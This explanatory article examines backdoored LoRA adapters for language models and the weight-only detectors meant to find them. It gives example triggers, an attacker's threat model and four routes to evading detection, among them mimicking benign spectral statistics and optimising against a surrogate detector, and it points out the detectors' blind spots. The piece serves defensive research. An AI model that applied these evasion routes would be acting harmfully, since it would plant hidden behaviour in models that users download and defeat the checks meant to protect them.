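# Can backdoored adapters be shaped to pass weight-based detectors?

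## Backdoored adapters and the attacker who knows the test

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a large neural network behaves without changing the network's own weights. For example, someone who wants a general-purpose language model to sort news stories can freeze the model's billions of weights and train only the adapter. Other people can then download the file and load it with the same base model to get the same news sorter. Since the file usually comes from a stranger, it may also carry behaviour that the stranger did not disclose. Researchers have built detectors that look for such behaviour in the weights, without running the model, and some of them make almost no mistakes on the published test collections. It is much less settled whether these detectors still work when the attacker knows the detection method.

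### How an adapter works

Most adapters for language models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Take one such matrix, W₀, with d rows and k columns. Given an input x, the original model computes W₀x. LoRA adds a second term:

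y = W₀x + BAx

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the number r, called the rank, is far smaller than d or k. Training changes A and B and leaves W₀ alone. B starts out as all zeros, so an untrained adapter has no effect. The product BA has the same shape as W₀. It is the adapter's update to that matrix, written ΔW. (Hu and colleagues also multiply it by a constant that sets its strength.)

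The full matrix has d × k entries, while the two thin ones have r × (d + k) in total. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix dimension and 8 as a rank. A square matrix of that size has 16,777,216 entries, and its adapter has 65,536, or one for every 256. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can keep the adapter separate and swap it for another, or add BA to W₀ once so that the model runs as fast as it did before.

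Files this small are easy to share, and people share many of them. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the largest public repository of models, reported 13 million users and more than two million public models. Independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and much of their work is adapting and redistributing other people's base models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that for newer generative models such as Llama 3, people overwhelmingly choose adapters over retraining the whole model.

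A downloader often has little information about a model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including adapters, and found that only 67% had a model card, the page where a developer describes what a model does and how it performs. The downloader also can't always rely on earlier users to have noticed a problem, since about half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads.

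### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a style of writing. In a harmless example from *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained adapters to label film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a backdoor in some of them. The trigger was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie with my friends last Friday." A model with the backdoor labels reviews normally unless that sentence appears anywhere in the review, in which case it answers "positive", however negative the review is.

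The same mechanism is more serious in an adapter used for security. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to detect prompts that try to hijack a language model. In one comparison, a clean adapter and a backdoored one both classified 95.7% of ordinary test prompts correctly, so a user who checked only accuracy could not have told them apart. When Lelle put the trigger phrase in front of the malicious prompts, the clean adapter let 1.7% of them through and the backdoored adapter let all of them through.

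### What the spectrum records

Many weight-only detectors use singular values. Any matrix is a sum of separate channels, each of which maps one direction in the input to one direction in the output and multiplies it by a strength. These strengths are the singular values, and the list of them from largest to smallest is the spectrum. A LoRA update of rank r has at most r nonzero singular values.

Two updates of the same overall size can have very different spectra. For example, one might have the singular values 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the other 3, 3, 3 and 3. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) uses the following measures, among others, to distinguish such updates.

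| Measure | Spectrum 5, 3, 1, 1 | Spectrum 3, 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size (root of the summed squares) | 6 | 6 |
| Concentration (largest value ÷ sum of values) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Stable rank (summed squares ÷ largest square) | 1.44 | 4 |
| Entropy (how evenly the strength is distributed) | 1.17 | 1.39 |

By this measure, a single direction accounts for half of the first update. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) argue that such concentration is suspicious because a backdoor is typically a simple rule, "on this trigger, give that response", and such a rule tends to dominate the update, which leaves concentrated singular values and low entropy. Pitzalis and colleagues add that a backdoor has to override whatever the model would otherwise have done, and that the adapter often learns it from a few highly influential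 examples. Both arguments are plausible, but they describe how training usually turns out, and the definition of a backdoor doesn't require a concentrated spectrum. The spectrum also leaves out the directions themselves, so two updates with identical singular values may respond to entirely different inputs.

### What a detector receives and returns

A weight-only detector uses only the adapter's weights, without a trigger, training data or output from the model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute five statistics for the update to each of four matrices in one layer, then convert the resulting twenty numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Their detector classifies an adapter as backdoored if the score reaches a threshold, which was 0.417 for one of their three base models. Other designs skip the summary statistics; Sun and colleagues, for example, feed the updates directly into a neural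 network.

These weight-only detectors are faster than behavioural tests, which run the model and examine what it does, and they don't depend on finding the trigger. A behavioural test may reveal nothing unless one of its inputs comes close to the trigger, which the defender does not know. But weight-only detectors have to be trained on adapters already labelled as benign or backdoored, so in practice a verdict of "backdoored" means that the file resembles the backdoored adapters in the training collection more than the benign ones.

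Judging the contest between attacker and detector takes four measures, and it is easy to confuse them. The attack success rate belongs to the adapter: it is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works. The false positive rate and the evasion rate belong to the detector. The first is the share of benign adapters that it flags, the second the share of backdoored adapters that it passes as benign. (In one experiment Sun and colleagues call the evasion rate "ASR on PEFTGuard", although ASR elsewhere in their paper is the attack success rate. Anyone who reads their results should keep the two apart.)

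Lowering the threshold catches more backdoored adapters but also flags more benign ones. The fourth measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

A defender still has to choose a threshold, however. In a repository of 100,000 adapters, 100 of them backdoored, a detector that catches all 100 with a 1% false positive rate would also flag 999 benign adapters, so about ten of every eleven flagged adapters would be benign. A high AUROC does not determine where to set the threshold. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that they set the threshold for their accuracy figures using the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which no real defender would have.

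### The attacker's position

The attacker in this literature trains an adapter and publishes it. In Lelle's account, the attacker controls the training data and procedure, can test the result as often as they like, and writes the description for users. They cannot change the base model, because its weights are public and anyone can verify them. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot influence what the defender does with the adapter once it is published. The defender has the adapter and the base model, but not the training data or the trigger.

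An attacker has the advantage of being able to test adapters against the detector in private and publish only the one that evades it best. The defender has an advantage too, since they can change the detector after the adapter is public.

How much the rehearsals are worth depends on what the attacker knows, and three levels are worth separating.

1. The attacker knows nothing about the detector, or does not care, and trains a backdoor in the ordinary way. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state that they assume an attacker of this kind.
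2. The attacker knows the method only. They have read which matrices the detector examines and which statistics it computes, but they do not have the trained detector or its threshold.
3. The attacker has a working copy: either the detector itself or a surrogate, an imitation that they trained themselves. They can score any adapter before publishing it.

An attacker at the second or third level who changes the adapter in order to pass is an adaptive attacker. The third level may be easier to reach than it sounds. Sun and colleagues released PADBench, a collection of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters, and they note that an attacker could use it to train a classifier. In their robustness test, they let the attacker train a second detector on the same data and with the same settings as theirs. This second detector may still disagree with the original on some adapters, which leaves the attacker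 with some uncertainty. But anyone who deploys a published detector should assume that attackers are at least at the second level, as security engineers have long done with ciphers and locks.

Whatever the attacker knows, they need the same adapter to be useful enough that people download it, contain a working backdoor, and pass the detector. An honest adapter is useful and will usually pass, and an ordinary backdoored adapter is useful and has a working backdoor, so the difficulty is in meeting all three requirements at once. Separate averages can hide this difficulty. If 80% of an attacker's adapters pass the detector and the backdoor works in 50% of them, the share that does both could be anything from 30% to 50%, and finding it requires checking both results for each adapter. How reliable the backdoor must be depends on its purpose. A trigger that works one time in five is a poor way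 to rig film reviews, but Sun and colleagues include weak backdoors in their collection because an adapter that occasionally produces toxic text is still a risk.

An attacker can try to get a backdoored adapter past a weight-based detector in four broad ways. They can keep the statistics the detector computes within the range typical of benign adapters. They can spread the change over many layers or directions, so that no single matrix stands out. They can merge the backdoored adapter with benign ones and publish the result. Or they can optimise the adapter until a surrogate detector scores it as benign. The first two require at most knowledge of the detection method, and the last requires a working copy of the detector, while merging may require no knowledge of the detector at all.

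### Why a high score is not a measure of security

AUROC describes how well a detector handles a randomly chosen backdoored adapter, which here means one drawn from the collection the researchers built using a handful of known attacks and no attempt at evasion. An AUROC of 1 therefore doesn't show that backdoors cannot get past the detector. It is informative about attackers whose adapters resemble that collection, within the usual limits of sample size. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 backdoored adapters for each base model, and the detector missed none. If future backdoored adapters came from the same source, catching 50 out of 50 would be good evidence (at the conventional 95% level) that the true evasion rate is below about 6%.

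An adaptive attacker searches all the useful, backdoored adapters for one that scores below the detector's threshold, rather than drawing one at random, and needs to find only one. The test result doesn't limit how likely that search is to succeed, because it describes the adapters that ordinary training tends to produce, and the attacker is deliberately looking for different ones. A detector could flag every backdoored adapter in a test set of any size and get the same score whether it would miss a large region of other dangerous adapters or none.

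Pitzalis and colleagues say that they did not evaluate an adversary who optimises an adapter to mimic benign spectral statistics. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that an attacker might spread the malicious update more diffusely. They expect that this would make the backdoor less effective, and they call robustness to such attacks an open problem. A defender most needs to know how much an attacker must give up to pass the detector. If passing ruins the backdoor or makes the adapter useless, the detector has done its job even though some files get through. But if an attacker can pass with an extra afternoon of training, the detector stops only careless attackers. That is still useful, because careless attackers exist and a detector that misses them is unlikely to catch more skilled ones, but it is much weaker protection than an AUROC of 1 suggests.

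## Detection results when the attacker does not adapt

Weight-only detectors are right almost every time when the attacker trains a backdoored adapter in the ordinary way and the defender has trained the detector on adapters built by the same recipe. Three detectors have results of this kind, and they differ in how much of the adapter's information they keep. PEFTGuard, from Sun and colleagues, is a neural network that reads every entry of the updates it examines. The detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which Pitzalis and colleagues call WSD (for weight-space detection), reduces an adapter to twenty numbers. Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector, Z-PEFT, keeps more than WSD but less than PEFTGuard. These differences matter once the attacker adapts, because an attacker can change whatever a detector discards without affecting the score.

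### What the detectors take from an adapter

All three designs work on attention, the part of each layer of a language model that relates the words of a text to one another. It uses four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly each word draws on every other word, the value matrix determines what information passes between them, and the output matrix carries the result back to the rest of the model.

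PEFTGuard uses the query and value updates from every layer. The shapes of an adapter's thin matrices A and B depend on its rank, but their product BA always has the same shape as the matrix it modifies, so Sun and colleagues compute the products and stack them. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers and matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the stack contains 64 matrices and about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights to each patch of its input, condenses the stack, and ordinary network layers then classify the adapter as backdoored or clean. Sun and colleagues build in no assumption about what a backdoor looks like, so the network has to learn that from labelled adapters.

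The condensing step matters. On adapters trained to sort news stories, the original network was 98.3% accurate. When Sun and colleagues replaced its convolutional layer with one that averages the values, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. A layer that keeps only the largest values reached 89.3%. Evidently the largest values carry a good part of the signal, and averaging destroys much of it.

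WSD uses only the twenty-first layer, with five statistics for each of the four attention matrices. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues rescale each of the twenty statistics by its mean and standard deviation in the training collection. A logistic regression, fitted separately for each base model, then combines them using learned weights to produce the score. To set the threshold, they use adapters held back from training. If every poisoned adapter in that group scores above every benign one, they place the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest poisoned score.

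Z-PEFT again uses the query and value updates of every layer, along with their sum as a third matrix, and splits each matrix by attention head. Each layer has several heads working in parallel (32 in Llama-2-7B), and each head has its own block of rows in the update. For each block, Pitzalis and colleagues compute sixteen numbers, the eight largest singular values and eight summaries of the spectrum. That makes 49,152 numbers for a Llama-2-7B adapter. PEFTGuard takes in 21,845 times as many. The classifier in Z-PEFT is again a logistic regression.

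### The statistics and how to compute them

Let σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ be the singular values of an update, from largest to smallest. Both spectral detectors use concentration, entropy, overall size (the Frobenius norm) and kurtosis.

- Concentration: E = σ₁ ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)
- Entropy: H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ), where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values
- Frobenius norm: ‖ΔW‖ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²)
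- Kurtosis: K = the average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ (the variance of x)², where x runs over a list of numbers with mean μ

An update with the spectrum (4, 1, 1, 1) has a concentration of 4/7, or 0.57, because its singular values add up to 7. Its entropy is 1.15, with the 4/7 share contributing 0.32 and the three 1/7 shares contributing 0.28 each. An update with a single nonzero singular value would have an entropy of 0. The Frobenius norm is the square root of 16 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 4.36. It measures the overall size of the update because it also equals the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

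Kurtosis is high when a few numbers lie very far from the rest. Pitzalis and colleagues compute it for the singular values and subtract 3, so that a normal distribution scores zero. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute it for the individual entries of the update, and the spectrum does not determine that number. For example, one 4×4 matrix might have a single entry of 4 and fifteen zeros, while another has 1 in every entry of the first two columns and −1 in every entry of the last two. Both have the spectrum (4, 0, 0, 0), but the kurtosis of the entries is about 14.1 in the first matrix and exactly 1 in the second. So WSD depends on whether the update is concentrated in a few entries as well as on the spectrum.

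Computing the singular values of a matrix with nearly 17 million entries is slow, and both papers avoid it with the same shortcut. A QR factorisation splits a tall matrix into a factor Q, whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other, and a small square factor R. Applied to B and to A turned on its side, it gives

B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, so ΔW = BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

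Multiplying by the two Q factors changes the directions in which the update acts but not how strongly it acts, so ΔW has the same nonzero singular values as the r × r matrix R_B R_Aᵀ. At rank 16, this matrix has 256 entries, compared with 16,777,216 in ΔW. It is enough to compute every statistic based on the spectrum, but not the kurtosis of the entries, for which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues still rebuild the full update.

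### Results on adapters from the same recipe

The three detectors have the following results on held-out test adapters made with the same recipe as the training adapters.

| Detector | Updates it uses | Numbers per adapter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | Query and value, all layers | 1.07 billion (Llama-2-7B) | 98.3% to 100% accuracy |
| Z-PEFT | Query, value and their sum, by head, all layers | 49,152 (Llama-2-7B) | AUROC 0.9986 |
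| WSD | Query, key, value and output, one layer | 20 | 100% accuracy |

The PEFTGuard figures cover eleven combinations of training dataset and attack, all on Llama-2-7B. Sun and colleagues trained benign and backdoored adapters on random subsets of the same text collections, and poisoned 5% of the training examples for the backdoored ones. The triggers included rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual grammatical structure and a biblical writing style. In further tests on one of these collections, PEFTGuard's accuracy was at least 98% for seven base models and for five variants of LoRA. PEFTGuard also worked with small training sets, reaching 97% accuracy with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200.

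Sun and colleagues also trained adapters that change only one kind of attention matrix (query, key or value). In all three cases, PEFTGuard detected every backdoored adapter and flagged no benign one. The signal it learns is therefore not tied to one particular matrix, at least when the backdoor can only be in one kind of matrix.

Z-PEFT's task was harder because Pitzalis and colleagues trained one detector on 23 configurations at once, with different datasets, attacks, LoRA variants and ranks, while Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each configuration. Z-PEFT's overall accuracy was 97.9%. Its accuracy was lowest for adapters of rank 2,048, at 90%, and for news-sorting adapters with a fixed-sentence trigger, at 92%.

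The smaller representation also greatly reduces memory use and computing time. At 4 gibibytes per adapter, PEFTGuard's input for 850 training adapters of rank 256 would take about 3.3 tebibytes of memory, while Z-PEFT's features for the same adapters fit in 164 mebibytes. In an experiment timed by Pitzalis and colleagues, feature extraction and training took about half an hour for Z-PEFT and under two minutes for WSD. PEFTGuard had not quite completed three passes through the data when it reached the 24-hour limit. A repository that receives thousands of adapters would therefore have good reason to prefer the smaller detectors if they were equally reliable.

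Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested WSD on adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, and it classified all 300 test adapters correctly. For each base model, they used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for training and calibration, and 50 of each for testing. The benign adapters for calibration came from eight datasets covering instructions, reasoning, question answering, code and classification, and those for testing came from four of the eight. Each poisoned adapter had one of two triggers, the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of its training data.

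This result applies to the version of WSD that produces twenty numbers. Pitzalis and colleagues describe WSD as combining the four attention updates and producing only five numbers, apparently because they worked from an earlier version of the paper. A comparison between Z-PEFT and the five-number version may therefore underrate the current detector.

WSD's test may be easier than detecting backdoors in a repository. The paper lists the benign adapters by training dataset but the poisoned ones by trigger, so a reader can't check whether the two groups had the same mix of underlying tasks. If they didn't, the regression could have learned to recognise a task instead of a backdoor. PEFTGuard's benchmark reduces this risk for its ordinary tasks by using the same source data for benign and backdoored adapters.

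Each adapter in the test also seems to modify only one layer, since Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe LoRA as applied at layer 21 and call the remaining layers "non-finetuned". Most published adapters modify many layers. A backdoor confined to four matrices in one layer has to show up there, while a backdoor in an ordinary adapter could leave little trace at the layer that WSD examines.

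### How much fifty benign adapters can establish

For each base model, WSD flagged none of the 50 benign test adapters, so its false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. The same limit applies to its evasion rate, because it caught all 50 backdoored adapters. If the true false positive rate were 1%, all 50 benign adapters would pass about 60% of the time, so a test of this size can barely distinguish a detector with that rate from one with no false positives.

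A detector with a false positive rate of p passes n benign adapters in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives the limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, the upper limit p on the false positive rate is 5.8%. The test is therefore consistent with anything from no false alarms to 5,800 in a repository of 100,000 benign adapters. Pooling the three base models gives 150 benign adapters and lowers the limit to about 2%, but this assumes that three separately trained detectors have the same false positive rate. To rule out a rate above 1%, a defender would need to test about 300 benign adapters without a false alarm, and to rule out a rate above 0.1%, about 3,000.

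PEFTGuard's perfect scores have a similar limit. Sun and colleagues hold out a fifth of each collection, and the training numbers they give for one instruction-following collection imply a test set of about 100 adapters, half of them benign. They repeated the training three times, which shows that the result doesn't depend on a lucky run but adds no adapters to the test set. Their results across many configurations are more reassuring, because a detector with a 6% false positive rate would have been unlikely to do so well in all of them.

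Another reason to rely only on held-out adapters is that some detectors use many features. With more features than training adapters, a linear classifier can usually separate the training set perfectly even if the labels are random. Z-PEFT has 49,152 features and PEFTGuard has over a billion inputs, so their accuracy on the training adapters would be almost no evidence that they can detect backdoors. This is much less of a problem for WSD, which has 20 features and 400 training adapters.

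These limits hold only for adapters from the same source as the test adapters. Testing more adapters from the same four datasets would not show how the detector classifies a backdoor-free adapter for, say, medical translation.

### Where the signal lies

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues attribute WSD's success to concentrated spectra. They measured how well each statistic alone separates benign from poisoned adapters, averaged over the four attention matrices. The Frobenius norm was the weakest, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.61 across the three base models, and the largest singular value was only slightly better. AUROCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.83 for concentration, 0.75 to 0.82 for entropy, and 0.79 to 0.98 for kurtosis. No single statistic separates the classes perfectly, so the 100% accuracy comes from combining them.

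The strongest individual result, 0.98 on Llama, comes from the kurtosis of the entries, which is not a property of the spectrum. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also count a statistic as informative whether poisoned adapters score higher or lower on it, because the direction of the difference can change from one base model to another. An AUROC of 0.8 for concentration therefore doesn't by itself show that the poisoned updates were more concentrated.

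In a study of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Lelle found a nearly opposite ranking. The adapters were trained to recognise prompt-injection attempts and modified 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. Four of the seven are attention matrices, and the other three belong to the MLP, which processes each word's representation separately after attention has mixed information between words. Lelle divided each update's Frobenius norm by the square root of its number of entries, so that large and small matrices could be compared, and then took the standard deviation of the 196 results. A high value means that training changed some matrices much more than others.

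This one number separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones, with an AUROC of 1. Lelle's measures of spectral concentration had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64, close to chance, and Lelle concludes that the data "decisively rejected" the idea of a backdoor as a dominant singular direction. That conclusion is too strong, because the average entropy of the MLP updates had an AUROC of 0.92 and was lower in the poisoned adapters, as the concentration account predicts. The spectrum was therefore informative, though the norms separated the two groups better.

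The norms of clean and poisoned adapters are also separated by less than Lelle's description suggests. In units of one ten-thousandth, the clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119. By these figures, the gap is 0.010, about a third of the clean range of 0.028. Lelle describes the gap as roughly an order of magnitude relative to the spread of the clean adapters.

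The separation is still unlikely to be luck. If the statistic had nothing to do with poisoning, the four clean adapters would have a 1 in 46,376 chance of getting the four lowest values, and the fact that Lelle tried nineteen statistics doesn't change that much. But Lelle set the threshold at the highest clean value, which guaranteed a false positive rate of zero on these adapters. A fifth clean adapter trained the same way would have a one in five chance of having the highest value of the five, and so of being flagged.

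Differences between the experiments could account for much of the disagreement about norms:

- Matrices: in Lelle's adapters, poisoning increased the average norm by 1.9% to 2.9% in the MLP matrices and by 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention matrices. WSD examines attention only, where the effect is smallest.
- Layers: Lelle's statistic measures uneven change across a whole network. WSD has just one layer to work with, so it cannot measure this.
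- Tasks: all of Lelle's clean adapters learned the same task from the same data and differed only in their random seed, which is why their values are within 3% of one another. WSD's benign adapters come from eight datasets. Their norms probably differ by much more than 3%, which would bury a shift of this size.
- Hidden behaviour: Lelle's backdoor makes the adapter give one of its two normal answers at the wrong time. The backdoors that WSD was tested on appear to produce a string such as "HACKED", which an honest adapter would never have learned. A new response of that kind may well need a stronger direction of its own.

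Of these, the difference in tasks matters most to a defender, because a repository contains adapters for thousands of tasks. A statistic that works only when all clean adapters have nearly the same norm needs clean reference adapters for every task. Even on the same task, this statistic performs poorly on a larger model, with an AUROC of only about 0.65 on the 7B version of Qwen.

Lelle also tested which matrices the backdoor needs. Lelle ran one backdoored adapter on 30 prompts containing the trigger, replacing the outputs of one type of matrix, in four consecutive layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. Without replacement, the backdoor worked on 73% of the prompts. Replacing the outputs of the MLP's final matrix in layers 18 to 21 reduced this to 3%, while replacing those of the value matrix never brought it below 47%. The test covered only one pair of adapters, but it suggests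 that when an adapter modifies the MLP, a backdoor may work mainly through matrices that PEFTGuard, WSD and Z-PEFT do not examine. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge this gap, since the PADBench adapters they used contain only query and value updates.

### Adapters flagged for backdoors that do not work

Lelle also trained three adapters, one each with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples. The trigger phrase never worked on the first two. On the third, it worked on 1.7% of the malicious prompts, the same rate as on a clean adapter. None of the three has a usable backdoor, but all three exceed the clean maximum on the norm statistic.

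| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Norm statistic (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four clean adapters) | 1.7% (one adapter) | 1.024 to 1.052 |
| 3 | 0% | 1.060 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.101 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.113 |
| 15 | 31% on average | 1.072 to 1.086 |
| 20 | 73% on average | 1.078 to 1.088 |

The adapter with 3 poisoned examples is only just above the clean range, and another random seed might have put it inside. The adapters with 5 and 10 are further out, by more than four standard deviations of the clean values. They also score higher than every adapter with 15 or 20 poisoned examples, even though the backdoors in those adapters often work, so the statistic does not measure the strength of a backdoor.

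So the statistic may reflect the training data rather than a backdoor. Each of Lelle's poisoned examples is a malicious prompt with the trigger in front and the label "benign", and the original prompt is still in the training set with the correct label. Until the model learns to use the trigger, it is being trained to give opposite answers to two nearly identical prompts. Training may have to change some matrices more to fit both, whether or not the adapter ends up with a working backdoor. A fairly simple check would be to add the same number of mislabelled prompts without a trigger and see whether the statistic rises as much.

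Some of the adapters used to test PEFTGuard and WSD may also have had weak or nonworking backdoors. Sun and colleagues included adapters with low attack success rates in one of their collections, and PEFTGuard still classified that collection perfectly, so it can flag an adapter even when the backdoor is weak. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no attack success rates for the poisoned adapters they used to test WSD, so some of those trained on 1% poisoned data may not have had a working backdoor.

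They do have some evidence of a link to the hidden behaviour itself. They converted the strongest direction of the output-matrix update in their Llama adapters into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and looked for tokens like "HACK" in the top 20, counting an absence as rank 21. The average rank was 21.0 in benign adapters, where such tokens never appeared. In poisoned adapters it was 4.75 with 5% poisoned data, 9.59 with 3%, and 20.35 with 1%. The strongest direction therefore seems to carry the attacker's response at the two higher rates, but usually not at 1%. WSD still flagged every test adapter at 1%, so it must rely on some other signal for at least some of them.

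A defender may want to flag a failed backdoor, since its publisher evidently tried to plant one. But if the detector responds to contradictory labels, it may also flag an honest publisher's adapter because the training data contains labelling mistakes. The source of the signal also matters when the attacker adapts. If the signal comes from what makes a backdoor work, removing it should weaken the backdoor, but if it is a side effect of how the attacker prepared the training data, preparing the data differently might remove it and leave the backdoor intact.

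## How detectors fare when conditions change without an adversary

The near-perfect results come from test adapters made by the same recipe as the training adapters. But whoever publishes an adapter chooses the trigger, base model, rank and LoRA variant. Honest publishers vary most of these for ordinary reasons, so a detector in a public repository will keep receiving combinations that its training collection lacks. If it fails on one of them, an adaptive attacker can look up the failure in the published results and use that combination, without a surrogate detector or any optimisation. A detector can't be expected to do better against such an attacker than it does on the worst of these variations, as long as using that variation has no drawback for the attacker.

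### Unfamiliar triggers

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on news-classification adapters with one kind of trigger, then tested it on adapters with the other kinds. Each cell gives accuracy and AUROC.

| Trained on | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Grammar | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100%, 1.00 | 50%, 0.67 | 50%, 0.72 | 50%, 0.66 |
| Fixed sentence | 54%, 0.85 | 98%, 1.00 | 54%, 0.89 | 64%, 0.97 |
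| Grammar | 57%, 0.83 | 61%, 0.85 | 99%, 1.00 | 95%, 0.99 |
| Biblical style | 50%, 0.80 | 50%, 0.72 | 50%, 0.85 | 100%, 1.00 |

Only one of the twelve transfers worked, from the grammatical trigger to the biblical style. This may be because both of these triggers rewrite the whole text, while the other two insert something into it. Six of the twelve transfers gave an accuracy of exactly 50%.

A detector that gives every adapter the same verdict scores exactly 50% on a test set that is half benign and half backdoored. The detector trained on rare words almost certainly labeled every adapter benign wherever it scored 50%. It had classified its own test set perfectly, and Sun and colleagues used the same benign news-sorting adapters for all four attacks, so it should have passed those adapters in the other tests too. A score of 50% then means that it also passed every backdoored adapter, an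 evasion rate of 100%. By the same reasoning, the detector trained on the fixed sentence caught only about 9% of the adapters with rare-word triggers.

The AUROC is higher because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose a detector scores benign adapters at about 0.02 and familiar backdoored adapters at about 0.98, with the threshold at 0.5. If adapters with an unfamiliar backdoor score about 0.1, they all pass because the threshold is too high to catch them. But they all still score higher than every benign adapter, so the AUROC is 1.

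A defender can partly repair this without any examples of the new attack by lowering the threshold until the detector flags, for example, 5% of known benign adapters. How many backdoored adapters this catches depends on how much their scores overlap with the benign ones, which can't be determined from the AUROC alone. With an AUROC of 0.97, a lower threshold can recover much of the lost detection. With an AUROC of 0.67, as in the transfer from rare words to the fixed sentence, the benign adapter scores higher in a third of the comparisons between a backdoored and a benign adapter, and changing the threshold doesn't change that ranking.

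Training on several attacks helps more. Sun and colleagues trained three copies of PEFTGuard, each on the same three attacks, and averaged the copies' weights. They also used contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent adapters with the same label similarly and adapters with different labels differently. On the attack left out of training, accuracy was 90% to 95% and AUROC 0.922 to 0.993. Much of the improvement came from a better-placed threshold. With the grammatical trigger left out, a single copy trained on the other three attacks had an AUROC of 0.972 but an accuracy of only 68%. Averaging three copies raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.993, and the accuracy to 91%. On familiar attacks, three of the four averaged detectors were 93% to 95% accurate, down from 98% to 100% for the detectors trained on a single attack.

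### Comparing the three detectors

Pitzalis and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Z-PEFT, PEFTGuard and WSD, training each on three of the news-sorting attacks and testing it on the fourth. The average AUROC was 0.943 for Z-PEFT, 0.840 for PEFTGuard and 0.468 for WSD, but the comparison is unfair to both older detectors.

They cut PEFTGuard's training short at the 24-hour limit and used neither averaging nor contrastive learning. The table also includes Sun and colleagues' own results for the averaged version.

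| Attack left out | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24 hours | PEFTGuard, averaged | WSD, five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| Grammar | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |

The averaged PEFTGuard has a mean AUROC of 0.963, about 0.02 above Z-PEFT's. This difference means little because the two sets of results come from different experiments. Z-PEFT is faster, but these results give no reason to think that its spectral features generalise better than the full weights.

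Pitzalis and colleagues also compare detectors trained on one attack and tested on another. Over the twelve transfers, Z-PEFT averages 0.872 and PEFTGuard 0.815, and Z-PEFT scores higher in eight. The rows of their table stand for the training attack, but they appear to have copied PEFTGuard's figures from a table where the columns do, so most of the individual comparisons are between different transfers. After transposing PEFTGuard's figures, the averages stay the same and Z-PEFT still scores higher in eight transfers. Six of these are the transfers from rare words and from the biblical style, where PEFTGuard was weak. Z-PEFT's largest loss is from grammar to rare words, where it scores 0.601 and PEFTGuard 0.828.

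The WSD result needs more caution because it comes from the five-number version instead of the current one, and that version did badly even when trained and tested on the same attack. Its AUROC was then 0.45 for rare words, 0.41 for grammar and 0.64 for the biblical style. It had hardly any signal on these adapters, so its 0.468 on unseen attacks is not a failure to transfer. The current version might do better because it keeps the four attention matrices separate. But the news-sorting adapters change only the query and value matrices, so it would have at most ten informative numbers, all from one layer.

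Variety in the training collection doesn't guarantee success either. Pitzalis and colleagues also left out one configuration at a time from their collection, which covers different tasks, ranks and variants of LoRA, and trained Z-PEFT on the rest. The worst result was an AUROC of 0.635, for the Alpaca backdoors, which make a general-purpose assistant produce toxic text when the prompt contains the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". Z-PEFT separates these adapters perfectly when its training set includes some of them. It did poorly here even though the training set contained similar backdoors that Sun and colleagues took from a closely related collection. Those backdoors also produce toxic text, but their trigger is a sentence that mentions Manchester United. The Alpaca backdoors are effective, with an average attack success rate of 96%.

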